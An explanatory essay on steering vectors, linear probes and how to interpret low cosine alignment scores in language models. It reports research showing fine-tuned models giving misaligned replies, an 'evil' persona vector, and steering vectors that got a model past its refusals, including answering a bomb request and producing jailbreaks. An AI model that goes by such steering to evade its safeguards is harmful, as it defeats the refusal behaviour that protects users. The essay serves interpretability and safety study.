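# Interpreting steering and probing directions in language models

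## Directions, probes and steering vectors

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and turns the result back into text. Researchers who study the numbers in between often find that a concept, such as honesty or positive sentiment, corresponds to a *direction*, which is a fixed proportion in which many of the numbers rise and fall together. A *probe* uses a direction to detect the concept in the text that the model is processing. A *steering vector*, also called an intervention vector, changes what the model writes so that more or less of the concept appears in it. Researchers usually name both after the concept, as in honesty probes, refusal directions and evil vectors. It is less clear how useful such a name is when the direction matches the concept only weakly.

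### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's *activation*. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model Braun (2025) studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A direction is a vector of length 1 in that 4,096-dimensional space, so directions differ only in where they point.

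The layers do not replace one another's work. They add to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write out the arithmetic in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. If x is a token's activation on entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward network transforms each token separately. The running sum is the *residual stream*. Because everything in it is a sum, a vector that a researcher adds at one layer goes into the input of all the layers above.

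The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that concepts, too, enter this sum as vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact version, in which an activation h encodes the concepts C₁ to Cₙ by adding up one vector for each:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If the concept vectors were all at right angles to one another, the dot product of h with the honesty vector would depend only on honesty, since every other term would contribute zero. When other concept vectors overlap with the honesty vector, those concepts also affect the dot product.

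The hypothesis has a strong form (all the features that a network uses are directions) and a weak form (some are). The strong form is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form is well supported but hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset for every claim. They also distinguish between two claims that papers often conflate. A successful linear probe supports the claim that the concept can be recovered from the activations, but not the claim that the model uses that representation to produce its output.

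The idea is older than today's models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Alain and Bengio later trained linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of neural networks, and these became known as linear probes. Braun traces steering from Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 used gradient descent to find vectors that made GPT-2 produce chosen sentences, to Turner and colleagues, whose 2023 *activation addition* method simply subtracted the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love". Zou and colleagues named the wider programme *representation engineering* in the same year. Panickssery and colleagues then averaged over hundreds of contrasting pairs instead of relying on one.

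### Building a direction

The most common way to build a direction is to take the *mean-difference vector*, which is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. A widely used example is the evil vector that Chen and colleagues built in 2025. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts for it.

The data begin as five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One half of a pair might direct the model to use deception and cruelty as tools, and the other half to be honest and kind. The model answers the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, which makes 200 replies. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give an idea of the result: asked about a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, the evil persona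 recommends keeping the money and returning the wallet empty. A second model, acting as judge, then scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard replies that fall short on either. For each remaining reply they average the activations at one chosen layer over all of its tokens. Finally they average over replies and subtract:

v = (mean of h over evil replies) − (mean of h over ordinary replies)

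Since both groups answer the same questions, the subject matter largely cancels. Any other consistent difference between the groups stays in v, including malice but possibly also vocabulary, tone or the habit of playing a part. The prompts for the "ordinary" replies explicitly ask for compassion and care, so those replies are not quite ordinary. The vector therefore runs from conspicuous kindness to conspicuous cruelty, with everyday indifference somewhere in between.

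The same 200 replies could instead train a *logistic-regression probe*. This is a classifier that estimates the probability that an activation comes from an evil reply as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the estimates fit the labels as well as possible. The probe's direction is w divided by its length. The mean difference depends only on the two averages, whereas w also reflects how widely the activations scatter around them. Some researchers also steer with w. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trains the classifier on replies to aligned and malicious system prompts, then rescales w so that adding it once moves an activation by the average distance between the two groups.

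A third kind of vector comes from gradient descent on the model's behaviour. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) describe a simple version in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*: take examples of desired and undesired outputs, add a vector to the activations, and keep adjusting it until the desired outputs become more likely. Other versions look for a direction that carries one particular difference. Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, used pairs of sentences such as "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is". Call their activations h₁ and h₂. For a candidate direction d of length one, the researcher replaces h₂ with

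h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂)·d) d

which takes the component along d from the "her" sentence and everything else from the "his" sentence. Gradient descent then looks for the d that brings the model's predictions as close as possible to those for the "her" sentence.

How closely the three recipes' directions match depends on the data. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) applied all three to one set of template film reviews, in which positive and negative versions differed only in an adjective and a verb. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the mean-difference and logistic-regression directions had a cosine of 0.99, and the gradient-trained direction had a cosine of about 0.87 with each of them. A random direction had a cosine below 0.03 with all three. The model was small and the reviews varied in almost nothing but sentiment, so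 this was an easy case compared with free-form replies to 20 questions, which vary in many other ways.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) supplies directions without contrasting texts. It is a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then labels each dictionary direction, or *SAE feature*, by inspecting the texts on which it is active.

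### Reading, steering and ablation

Researchers perform three operations with a finished direction. *Reading* takes the dot product of the direction w with an activation:

score = w·h

A high score counts as evidence that the concept is present. *Steering* adds a multiple of the vector while the model generates text:

h → h + a·v

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes away from the concept. *Ablation* removes the activation's component along v, also called its projection on v:

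h → h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

A two-dimensional example shows what each operation does. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Reading gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with a = 3 changes h to (3.8, 3.4), whose reading is 5. Ablation changes h to (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0.

The length of v affects steering but not ablation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point about a well-known study of refusal, in which Arditi and colleagues added a mean-difference vector at full length in one experiment and projected out its direction in another. Both interventions worked, and they counted both as evidence for a single refusal direction, although the two experiments test slightly different things. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale their vectors to the typical length of the activations they steer, so that a becomes a fraction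 of that length and strengths stay comparable.

Ablating (removing) a direction can have large effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Soligo and colleagues on a model that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow dataset. The model gave misaligned replies 17% of the time. Removing one mean-difference direction at every layer cut the rate to 0.25%, and removing it at a single layer cut it to 4%. Soligo and colleagues cautioned that the representation could still have several dimensions, even though removing one direction worked. A direction that works well as a probe can also work poorly as a steering vector.

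### Where the name comes from

These formulas produce a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Its name, such as "evil", comes from the person who wrote the prompts or sorted the texts, not from the formulas. Wehner and colleagues say that such a vector has an *intended* relationship to the model's own representation of the concept, meaning one that the researcher intends.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) built misalignment directions from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies, all written by one model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. They warn that the directions may also encode the content or style of those replies, so they use the directions to trace which parts of the network contribute to them rather than to measure misalignment directly. Adding the direction made the models' replies more misaligned, which shows that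 it has some bearing on misalignment but doesn't rule out that it encodes other things too.

The choice of data also determines which version of a concept a vector captures. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited evil behaviour in three formats: a description of a character, a dialogue and a narrated story. All three produced working vectors, but each brought out different facets of evil. In the replies used to build their main evil vector, some kinds of evil were rare throughout, including cruelty from wounded pride and harm done for an ideal, so the vector is narrower than its name suggests. Braun compared seven types of prompt across 36 datasets and found that, for the same behaviour, different prompts gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well.

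One vector may also fit several names. Fabien warns that a direction can pass all its maker's tests because the network computes something quite different that happens to be useful in those cases. Testing far from the training data reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Four kinds of alignment score

An *alignment score* is any number that measures how well a direction matches the concept it is named for. Researchers use four kinds, which measure different things.

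| Score | What it compares | Usual scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | The direction with a *reference direction*, one that researchers take to stand for the concept | −1 to 1, with 0 for a right angle |
| Detection score | Readings along the direction with labels on texts | Accuracy, with 50% for guessing between two equal groups |
| Feature match | The direction with SAE features whose labels mention the concept | Often a cosine with the feature |
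| Judge's rating of steered text | What the model writes under steering with a description of the concept | Often 0 to 100 |

A cosine is only as reliable as its reference direction, which somebody also had to build from data and name. It also requires a way of measuring angles in activation space. Matching a direction to a feature carries over any mistake in the feature's label. A judge's rating depends on the strength a as well as on the direction, and it misses *side effects*, the changes that steering makes apart from the named concept, unless somebody tests for them.

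The scores can easily disagree. Tigges and colleagues used their sentiment directions to pick out the most positive and most negative words in ordinary web text and had GPT-4 check the results. The mean-difference direction was right 80% of the time and the logistic-regression direction 89%, even though the cosine similarity between the two was 0.99. A judge's rating can also look low for a vector that plainly works. In one of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests, steering toward evil raised the average rating by 11 points on a 100-point scale, from 1.5. Calling a direction "weakly aligned" without saying which score is weak therefore leaves out most of the information.

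Even a stated cosine needs interpreting. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also built vectors from versions of a model saved partway through its training. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining, the long first phase of training on raw text. Early vectors still steered the finished model toward the traits they were named after. Their names were sound despite the low cosine, but the researchers had other evidence for them, because they had built both sets of vectors by the same procedure and tested the early ones on the model's behaviour.

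Often a direction matches its named concept only weakly, and there is no other support for its name. Part of the mismatch may be *estimation noise*, which would change if the direction were re-estimated from a fresh sample of the same kind of data. Part may be *off-target content*, which has a stable effect or meaning other than the named concept. If the direction is nearly all noise, no name will fit it, but if it is nearly all off-target content, it may deserve a different name. A weak match therefore leaves open whether the current name, or any name, tells us something about the direction.

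## What a low alignment score measures

Suppose an honesty vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the reference direction for honesty, in a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers. Two random directions would almost never match that well, yet 96% of the vector's squared length lies outside the reference direction. The cosine therefore has to be interpreted before it can count as evidence for or against the vector's name. The same is true of any feature match reported as a cosine.

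### The arithmetic of a cosine of 0.2

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, w) = (u·w) / (|u| |w|)

We can find the chance level by scaling both vectors to length 1 and rotating the coordinate system so that its first axis lies along w. The cosine is then u's first coordinate. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, so if u points in a random direction, each square averages 1/d. The first coordinate is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, or 1/64 (about 0.016) for d = 4,096, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the full distribution, which centres on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and uses three standard deviations as the threshold for a meaningful cosine. That threshold is 0.108 in 768 dimensions and would be 0.047 in 4,096,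 where a cosine of 0.2 is nearly 13 standard deviations above zero.

Now split the honesty vector v, of length 1, into a part along the reference direction w and a remainder r at right angles to it:

v = 0.2w + r

By Pythagoras, the squared length of r is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, so r has length 0.98. Adding w to an activation moves it one unit along the concept. Adding v moves it only 0.2 units, so v must be five times as long to have the same effect:

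5v = w + 5r

The remainder 5r has length 4.9. To gain one unit of honesty, the researcher also moves the activation 4.9 units in some other direction.

| Cosine | Standard deviations above chance (d = 4,096) | Share of squared length | Length needed to match the reference | Length of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 1% | 10 | 9.95 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 4% | 5 | 4.90 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 25% | 2 | 1.73 |
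| 0.9 | 57.6 | 81% | 1.11 | 0.48 |

The effect of those 4.9 units depends on their direction. If they were spread evenly over the other 4,095 dimensions, they would change the reading for any one other concept by only about 0.08. If they all lay along the direction for formality, for example, the vector would align far more with formality than with honesty. The cosine with honesty is 0.2 in both cases, so it does not show whether the remainder is noise, as some researchers argue it is.

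### Why 1/√d is the wrong baseline

Cosines between concept vectors from a real model can vary far more than cosines between random directions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the cosines between vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread, justice and orchids, in Gemma 3 27B. Each vector is the activation at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" minus the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. The activations have 5,376 dimensions, so cosines between random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.014. The measured cosines averaged 0.032, but their standard deviation was 0.281, about 20 times as large. Random directions would have that standard deviation in a space of only 13 dimensions. If the measured cosines follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of all pairs have a cosine above 0.2, which is 0.6 standard deviations above the mean.

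The spread is so wide because the vectors share a few large components. In the Gemma set, the direction along which the vectors vary most accounts for 18.4% of their variance. It seems to run from vague or uncertain subjects to factual ones, since the output tokens it promotes include "facts" and "knowledge", and those it suppresses include "confused" and "ambiguous". Two concepts at the same end of this direction will have a positive cosine even if their meanings have little else in common.

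*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as warmth and coldness. In Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, four directions accounted for half of the vectors' total squared length and 46 accounted for 90%. By the paper's summary measure, the effective number of directions is 10.3, which implies that two vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.31 in absolute value. The largest shared component separates good from bad. As a check, the researchers built a sentiment direction from five-star and one-star Amazon reviews. Its cosine with the average of all the concept vectors was about 0.3.

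This shared component can produce a weak match by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for earning trust as opposed to breaking it had a cosine of 0.90 with the good–bad component. A new vector for something quite different could have a cosine of 0.2 with the trust vector only because it points slightly toward things people approve of.

A better baseline than random directions is the set of cosines between the reference direction and other concept vectors extracted from the same model and layer with the same procedure. For warmth versus coldness in Qwen3-8B, the median cosine with the other 1,035 vectors was 0.163. A cosine of 0.2 with warmth is therefore ordinary for a concept vector, although it is far higher than random directions would give.

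### Centring and the choice of inner product

A cosine measures the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. Activations are spread unevenly around the origin because they share a large common component, so even unrelated activations point in similar directions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows that average cosines between activations in typical transformers are well above what we would expect if activations had no preferred direction.

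*Centring* means subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine. Suppose two activations are m + a and m + b, where the common part m has length 3, a and b have length 1, and all three are at right angles to each other. The dot product is 9 and each activation has squared length 10, so the cosine is 0.9. Centring removes m and leaves a and b, whose cosine is 0. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes a drawback of centring. Once the common part is gone, cosines in high dimensions cluster near zero, and a little noise can change which of several candidates looks closest.

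Centring matters more for a cosine between a vector and a single activation than for a mean-difference vector, where m appears in both averages and cancels. For mean-difference vectors, the important choice is what to subtract. Scherbakov and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted from each emotion the average of all the others. Most emotions on the list were negative, so a vector for calm would mostly distinguish positive from negative feeling, and its meaning would change whenever somebody edited the list. Scherbakov and colleagues instead subtract a named opposite, so the calm vector runs from anxious to calm.

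A cosine also depends on the *inner product*, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product weights every coordinate equally. Rotating the space or scaling it uniformly leaves cosines unchanged, but stretching it unequally can change them, as Yao and colleagues point out. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Stretching the first axis by a factor of three turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

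In some parts of a model, this kind of stretching doesn't change what the model computes. Attention, for example, compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by taking dot products. Stretching all the queries this way and shrinking the keys to compensate would change the cosines among the keys but leave every output the same. Those cosines therefore depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights is used to describe the model. This argument does not apply to the residual stream, where researchers usually build steering vectors. Even there, the cosine between a probe and a steering vector depends on the choice of inner product, and the two vectors may differ for good reason.

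Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a principled choice. Their *causal inner product* makes two concepts perpendicular if they are causally separable, meaning that either can change without the other, as with the language of a word and the gender it refers to. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a version that adjusts for covariance:

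⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ w

Here Σ is the covariance of the model's output vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. The formula gives less weight to directions in which these vectors vary a lot. It is equivalent to *whitening* the space (rescaling it so that the output vectors spread equally in all directions) and then taking ordinary dot products. If the output vectors in the example above spread three times as widely along the first axis, whitening would divide the first coordinate by three and bring the cosine back from 0.8 to 0.

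The resulting right angles are weak evidence about what the model has learned. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) examined later work that used this geometry for categories and hierarchies of concepts. They argued that its orthogonality results are trivially true in high dimensions, and found the same pattern when they whitened random output vectors instead of a trained model's. Park and colleagues' inner product may still be a sensible way to measure angles. But whitening tends to shrink the cosines between unrelated concepts too, so a researcher who whitens needs to recompute the baseline.

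### How estimation noise lowers a cosine

Both vectors in a cosine comparison are estimated from a limited number of texts, so even two vectors for exactly the same concept will have a cosine below 1. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, works out how far below 1 the cosine falls for mean-difference vectors.

Let δ be the length of the true difference between the two averages, and let σ be the standard deviation of single activations in each coordinate. With n texts on each side, split the data into halves and build a vector from each half. Each average now rests on n/2 texts, so its error has variance 2σ²/n in every coordinate. Subtracting one average from the other doubles this to 4σ²/n, and adding up all d coordinates gives 4dσ²/n. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they add nothing to the dot product, which stays at δ². They do make both vectors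 longer. The expected cosine between the halves, or *split-half agreement*, is roughly

δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n)

Agreement rises with more texts and with a wider gap between the two groups. Varshney measured this gap, δ, between harmful and harmless prompts in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found it to be 33 to 61 times σ. With 256 prompts on each side, the halves agreed at 0.98 to 0.99, and the formula was accurate to within 0.001. Agreement is much lower for subtler concepts. If δ were only 10 times σ, 100 texts per side in 4,096 dimensions would give an agreement of about 0.38.

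The same reasoning applies to vectors for two different concepts. Noise lengthens each vector but leaves the dot product alone, so

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the agreements between independent estimates of each vector. A true cosine of 0.5, with agreements of 0.6 and 0.4, becomes 0.5 × √0.24 = 0.245. Dividing the observed cosine by the square root recovers the true value. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this correction for correlations in 1904.

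The agreements must refer to the same amount of data as the vectors under comparison. If 0.6 and 0.4 came from half-samples but the researcher compares vectors from the full samples, the correction goes too far. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text affects models' answers, uses a standard formula to convert a half-sample agreement r into a full-sample one:

r(full) = 2r / (1 + r)

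This step raises 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.75 and 0.57, and the expected cosine from 0.245 to 0.33. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) skips it when correcting correlations, and so treats the result as a diagnostic rather than a calibrated estimate. The paper also sets a useful lower limit of 0.3 on an effect's split-half agreement, below which a small correlation is no evidence that a relationship is absent.

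If the reference direction has almost no noise, the correction can show how much of the honesty vector's low alignment score of 0.2 is due to noise in the vector itself. If independent estimates of the vector agree at only 0.04, noise could explain the whole shortfall, since √0.04 = 0.2. If they agree at 0.99, noise explains almost none of it, and the 96% of the vector's squared length that lies outside the reference direction is nearly all off-target content.

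Low agreement also suggests that the vector may steer unreliably. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours where the activation differences from individual training examples pointed in similar directions.

Some studies now judge cosines against split-half agreement instead of against 1. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does this when comparing a direction for the cost of false negatives with one for the cost of false positives. Varshney did the same to test whether storing a model's weights in 4 bits changes its refusal direction. The cosine between the original and compressed models' directions was 0.965. That is close to 1 but lower than the agreement between split halves within the compressed model, which was 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the direction did change.

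The correction assumes that the two vectors' errors are independent. Vectors built from the same texts share some of their errors, which can raise the cosine instead of lowering it. The correction also does not remove off-target content.

### Telling 1,036 concepts apart

*From Stories to Features* reports these measurements on a large scale. For each pair of opposites, the only human input was a short description of the contrast. A language model then invented a setting and wrote two stories from it, one for each side. The full set, written by two different models, covers five languages and ten genres, such as diaries, news reports and fables. It has 1,000 stories per side for every pair, about two million in all, and cost roughly $500 to produce. The researchers ran the stories through models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), averaged the residual-stream activations over each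 story after its first 50 tokens, and took the mean difference between the two sides.

They then varied the number of stories and measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random story from one side gets a higher reading than a random story from the other. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Stories per side | Detection score (AUROC) | Cosine between independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
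| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories per side, more than half of each vector's squared length was noise, but the vectors still separated new stories well. A low cosine between two such vectors would therefore be weak evidence about whether they detect the same concept. The noise also shrank as expected in theory. Using sixteen times as many stories should cut the noise's squared length by a factor of 16, which would raise an agreement of 0.39–0.47 to 0.91–0.93, the range that the researchers measured. The agreement at 500 stories is somewhat higher than this calculation gives, probably because that test kept each story together with its opposite, so quirks of their shared setting cancelled out.

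A detection score can also make a direction look worse than it is if the probe's threshold is wrong. In a constructed test, Varshney shifted all of a probe's readings by a constant. Accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55%, but the AUROC did not change because the ranking was the same.

Some concepts needed many more stories than others. Agreement rose most slowly for concepts whose two sides used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying, egoism versus altruism, and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% in every model. The vector for uniformity versus diversity settled quickly, so a low cosine for an honesty vector is more likely to reflect a shortage of data than the same cosine for a uniformity vector.

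Many of the concepts are related, so some of their vectors are bound to be close. The nearest to warmth versus coldness was empathy versus indifference, with a cosine of 0.943, followed by emotional availability versus withdrawal at 0.887 and care versus harm at 0.850. To check whether these neighbours were noisy copies of one direction, the researchers split each concept's stories in half. They measured the similarity between the concept's vectors from the two halves, corrected that figure to estimate its value for the full sample, and compared it with the concept's similarity to its nearest neighbour. They also measured similarity to the neighbour across halves, so that shared noise could not inflate it.

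The comparison measures the distance between two directions by the sine of the angle between them, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. Empathy and warmth have a cosine of 0.943, which corresponds to a sine of 0.33. A typical split-half agreement of 0.994 becomes 0.997 for the full sample, which corresponds to a sine of 0.08. On these figures, empathy is about four times as far from warmth as noise would explain. The actual ratio was above 2.4 for every concept in all three models, so even the closest neighbours were distinct directions.

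The vectors were distinct relative to sampling noise, but other changes to the data moved them much further. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors built from one model's stories with vectors for the same concepts built from the other model's stories, the median cosine was only about 0.87. Each set still classified the other's stories almost perfectly, with median AUROCs of 0.993 to 0.998. Changing the vocabulary usually moved the vectors less. When they replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts with neutral ones such as "thing" and "place", eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original, although one, for utilitarian arguments, fell to 0.78.

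Having a different model write the stories therefore changes a typical concept vector by more than the difference between the warmth and empathy vectors. The writing model's influence is stable, so adding more stories from the same model would not remove it, and a split-half test cannot detect it. The same influence affects any comparison that uses one of these vectors as a reference direction.

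## The argument that a weakly aligned direction acts as noise

If an honesty vector has a cosine of only 0.2 with the reference direction, one response is to dismiss it as noise. The argument for doing so has no standard statement, but a reasonable reconstruction runs as follows:

1. A vector's name describes only the component that lies along the reference direction.
2. When the cosine is low, that component is a small part of the vector. At 0.2 it accounts for 4% of the squared length.
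3. The remainder has nothing to do with the named concept, so it acts on the model as noise.
4. Adding the vector therefore mostly perturbs the model at random, and the name is a poor guide to what the vector does.

The first two steps follow from geometry, provided that researchers chose the concept and its reference direction well. The third step is harder to assess because "noise" can mean estimation noise, off-target content or an *inert component*, which makes no difference to the output.

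Whether a weakly aligned direction acts as noise depends on what the rest of the direction contains. An inert component cannot perturb the model, however large it is. Off-target content changes the output in a repeatable, describable way, so the change isn't random. Estimation noise fits the argument best, but it still has some structure. It comes from differences between texts, so it lies mostly in directions along which activations already vary. In one researcher's informal experiments on GPT-2, random directions with this kind of variation affected the output much more than uniformly random ones.

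### Rebuilding the vector

Estimation noise, which enters while a concept vector is being learned, is a problem for steering, and *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it the primary challenge. It is the easiest kind of noise to reduce. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of the mean-difference vector falls in proportion to 1/N when the texts about the concept stay fixed and the comparison texts are N random samples.

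Whether the noise argument applies in this sense therefore depends on the amount of data. For example, Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors were mostly noise with eight stories per side but had almost no noise with 500.

For some behaviours, the activation differences from individual training examples point in many directions. Braun takes this as a sign that the behaviour has no good linear representation, so adding the same vector every time is the wrong kind of intervention. More examples would give a more precise estimate of the average difference, but adding that average would still steer the model badly.

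*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, describes vectors that change with every training run but still work. In one task, a model has to learn that a codename such as "City 12345" stands for London. Gradient descent finds a vector that produces this knowledge when added at the codename's last token. The obvious alternative, the average activation on "London" minus the activation on the codename, also performs well in early layers. Yet the learned vector has a very low cosine with this difference vector. Retraining with different random seeds gives vectors with low cosines to one another, so much of each learned vector depends on its particular training run.

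### More than 800 orthogonal vectors for writing code

*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) reports a more extreme case. It builds on Mack and Turner's MELBO method, which looks for a fixed-length vector that changes later activations as much as possible, without specifying a concept in advance. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 numbers, adding one such vector at layer 8 made the model answer in Python, even when asked how to build a bomb.

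The author then trained a new vector to reproduce the first one's effect on the activations at layer 16. After each training step, the algorithm removed any component along the first vector, so the two stayed orthogonal. Each later vector had to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The search produced 1,558 vectors before they began to shrink to zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in languages such as JavaScript. Most of the later ones led to refusals or jailbreaks, which are answers to requests that the model would normally refuse.

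If the original vector is the reference direction for coding, all the others have a cosine of zero with it. The noise argument would imply that they are all noise, but hundreds of them make the model write code.

A defender of the argument could reply that the original was a poor reference, and that all 800 vectors share a component along some true coding direction c. Geometry limits how large that component can be. Scale the vectors to length 1 and call them u₁ to uₙ. Because they are at right angles, they can serve as axes of a coordinate system, in which the coordinates of c are its cosines with them. The squares of these coordinates cannot add up to more than the squared length of c, which is 1:

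(u₁·c)² + (u₂·c)² + … + (uₙ·c)² ≤ 1

If every cosine is at least δ, the left side is at least nδ², so

n ≤ 1/δ²

For n = 800, δ can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Some vectors can have larger cosines with c only if others have smaller ones. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√2048, or 0.022, so 0.035 is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero. About one random direction in 18 would have a cosine with c at least that large.

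Length could make up for some of the weak alignment. The new vectors had lengths of around 20, compared with 7 for the original. A vector of length 20 that has a cosine of 0.035 with c moves an activation 0.7 units along c, which the original could do with a cosine of 0.1. But if moving 0.7 units along c were enough to make the model write code, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also do so. That would be surprising and easy to check.

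Commenters on the post disagreed about whether averaging the vectors could settle the question. If each vector moves an activation 0.7 units along c, so does their average, and their other components partly cancel. The average should therefore steer at least as well, but the average of the first 20 vectors led to a refusal, the average of the first three led to a jailbreak, and the average of the first two produced code only some of the time. One commenter concluded that something nonlinear was happening.

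Another pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors of length a gives a vector of length a/√n. The average of 20 vectors had a length of only about 4.5, and the author had already found that single vectors stopped working when shortened to 7. When the author multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, steering with the averages produced code again. The correction gave more mixed results for other behaviours. For example, averages of vectors for posing science problems sometimes produced jailbreaks instead.

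The rescaled averages show that the coding vectors can work together, but the results still don't fit the simplest linear account. Before rescaling, the average of 20 vectors moved activations as far along c as a typical single vector did, yet it failed. Total length also seems to matter, as it would if later layers corrected small disturbances. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) describe such a mechanism in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They found separate basins, or regions of stability, along steering directions, and steering moved activations between them. The model was more likely to switch to a target language when they adjusted the strength so that activations crossed the boundary than when they used a fixed strength. A similar boundary could explain why shortened coding vectors had no effect.

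The post offers two hypotheses about the vectors' origin. The model may store a common concept such as coding in several orthogonal ways, so it can use whichever interferes least with the other concepts present. The author doubted that this would require 800 copies. Or the vectors may be adversarial, meaning unnatural inputs that happen to trigger the behaviour. Their unusual length fits this explanation, but they worked on many kinds of prompt, and the search found different numbers of them for different behaviours. One test would be to have the model write a lot of code normally and check whether these directions are strongly active.

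### Measuring alignment at a later layer

Orthogonal vectors can have similar effects later in the model, because the layers above the point of addition compute a nonlinear function that can turn perpendicular inputs into almost the same output. One commenter steered the model with many of the coding vectors on a question about feeding a cat and found that the resulting activations at layer 16 were nearly parallel, although the last vectors in the series matched the first less well and did not always produce code. Random vectors gave much lower cosine similarities.

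This agreement is partly a result of the search, which trained the vectors to match at layer 16, though on a different prompt. Two vectors from Mack and Turner's own work are a cleaner case. Both stopped a model from refusing, and the search had forced them to be orthogonal without training them to have the same effect. The changes they caused in later activations had a cosine of 0.52 over all tokens and 0.87 at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The average over all pairs of vectors from that search was 0.25, so some of the agreement was unrelated to refusal.

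If a vector has a low cosine similarity with the reference direction at the layer where a researcher adds it, that is weak evidence that the two work differently. Comparing the changes they cause a few layers later is a better test.

### Components that leave the output unchanged

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector's effect on the output can never reveal its direction uniquely. Let o(h) be the model's logits, the scores that it gives to each possible next token, when a token's activation is h. For a small push,

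o(h + a·v) ≈ o(h) + a·Jv

where the matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. Suppose that some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

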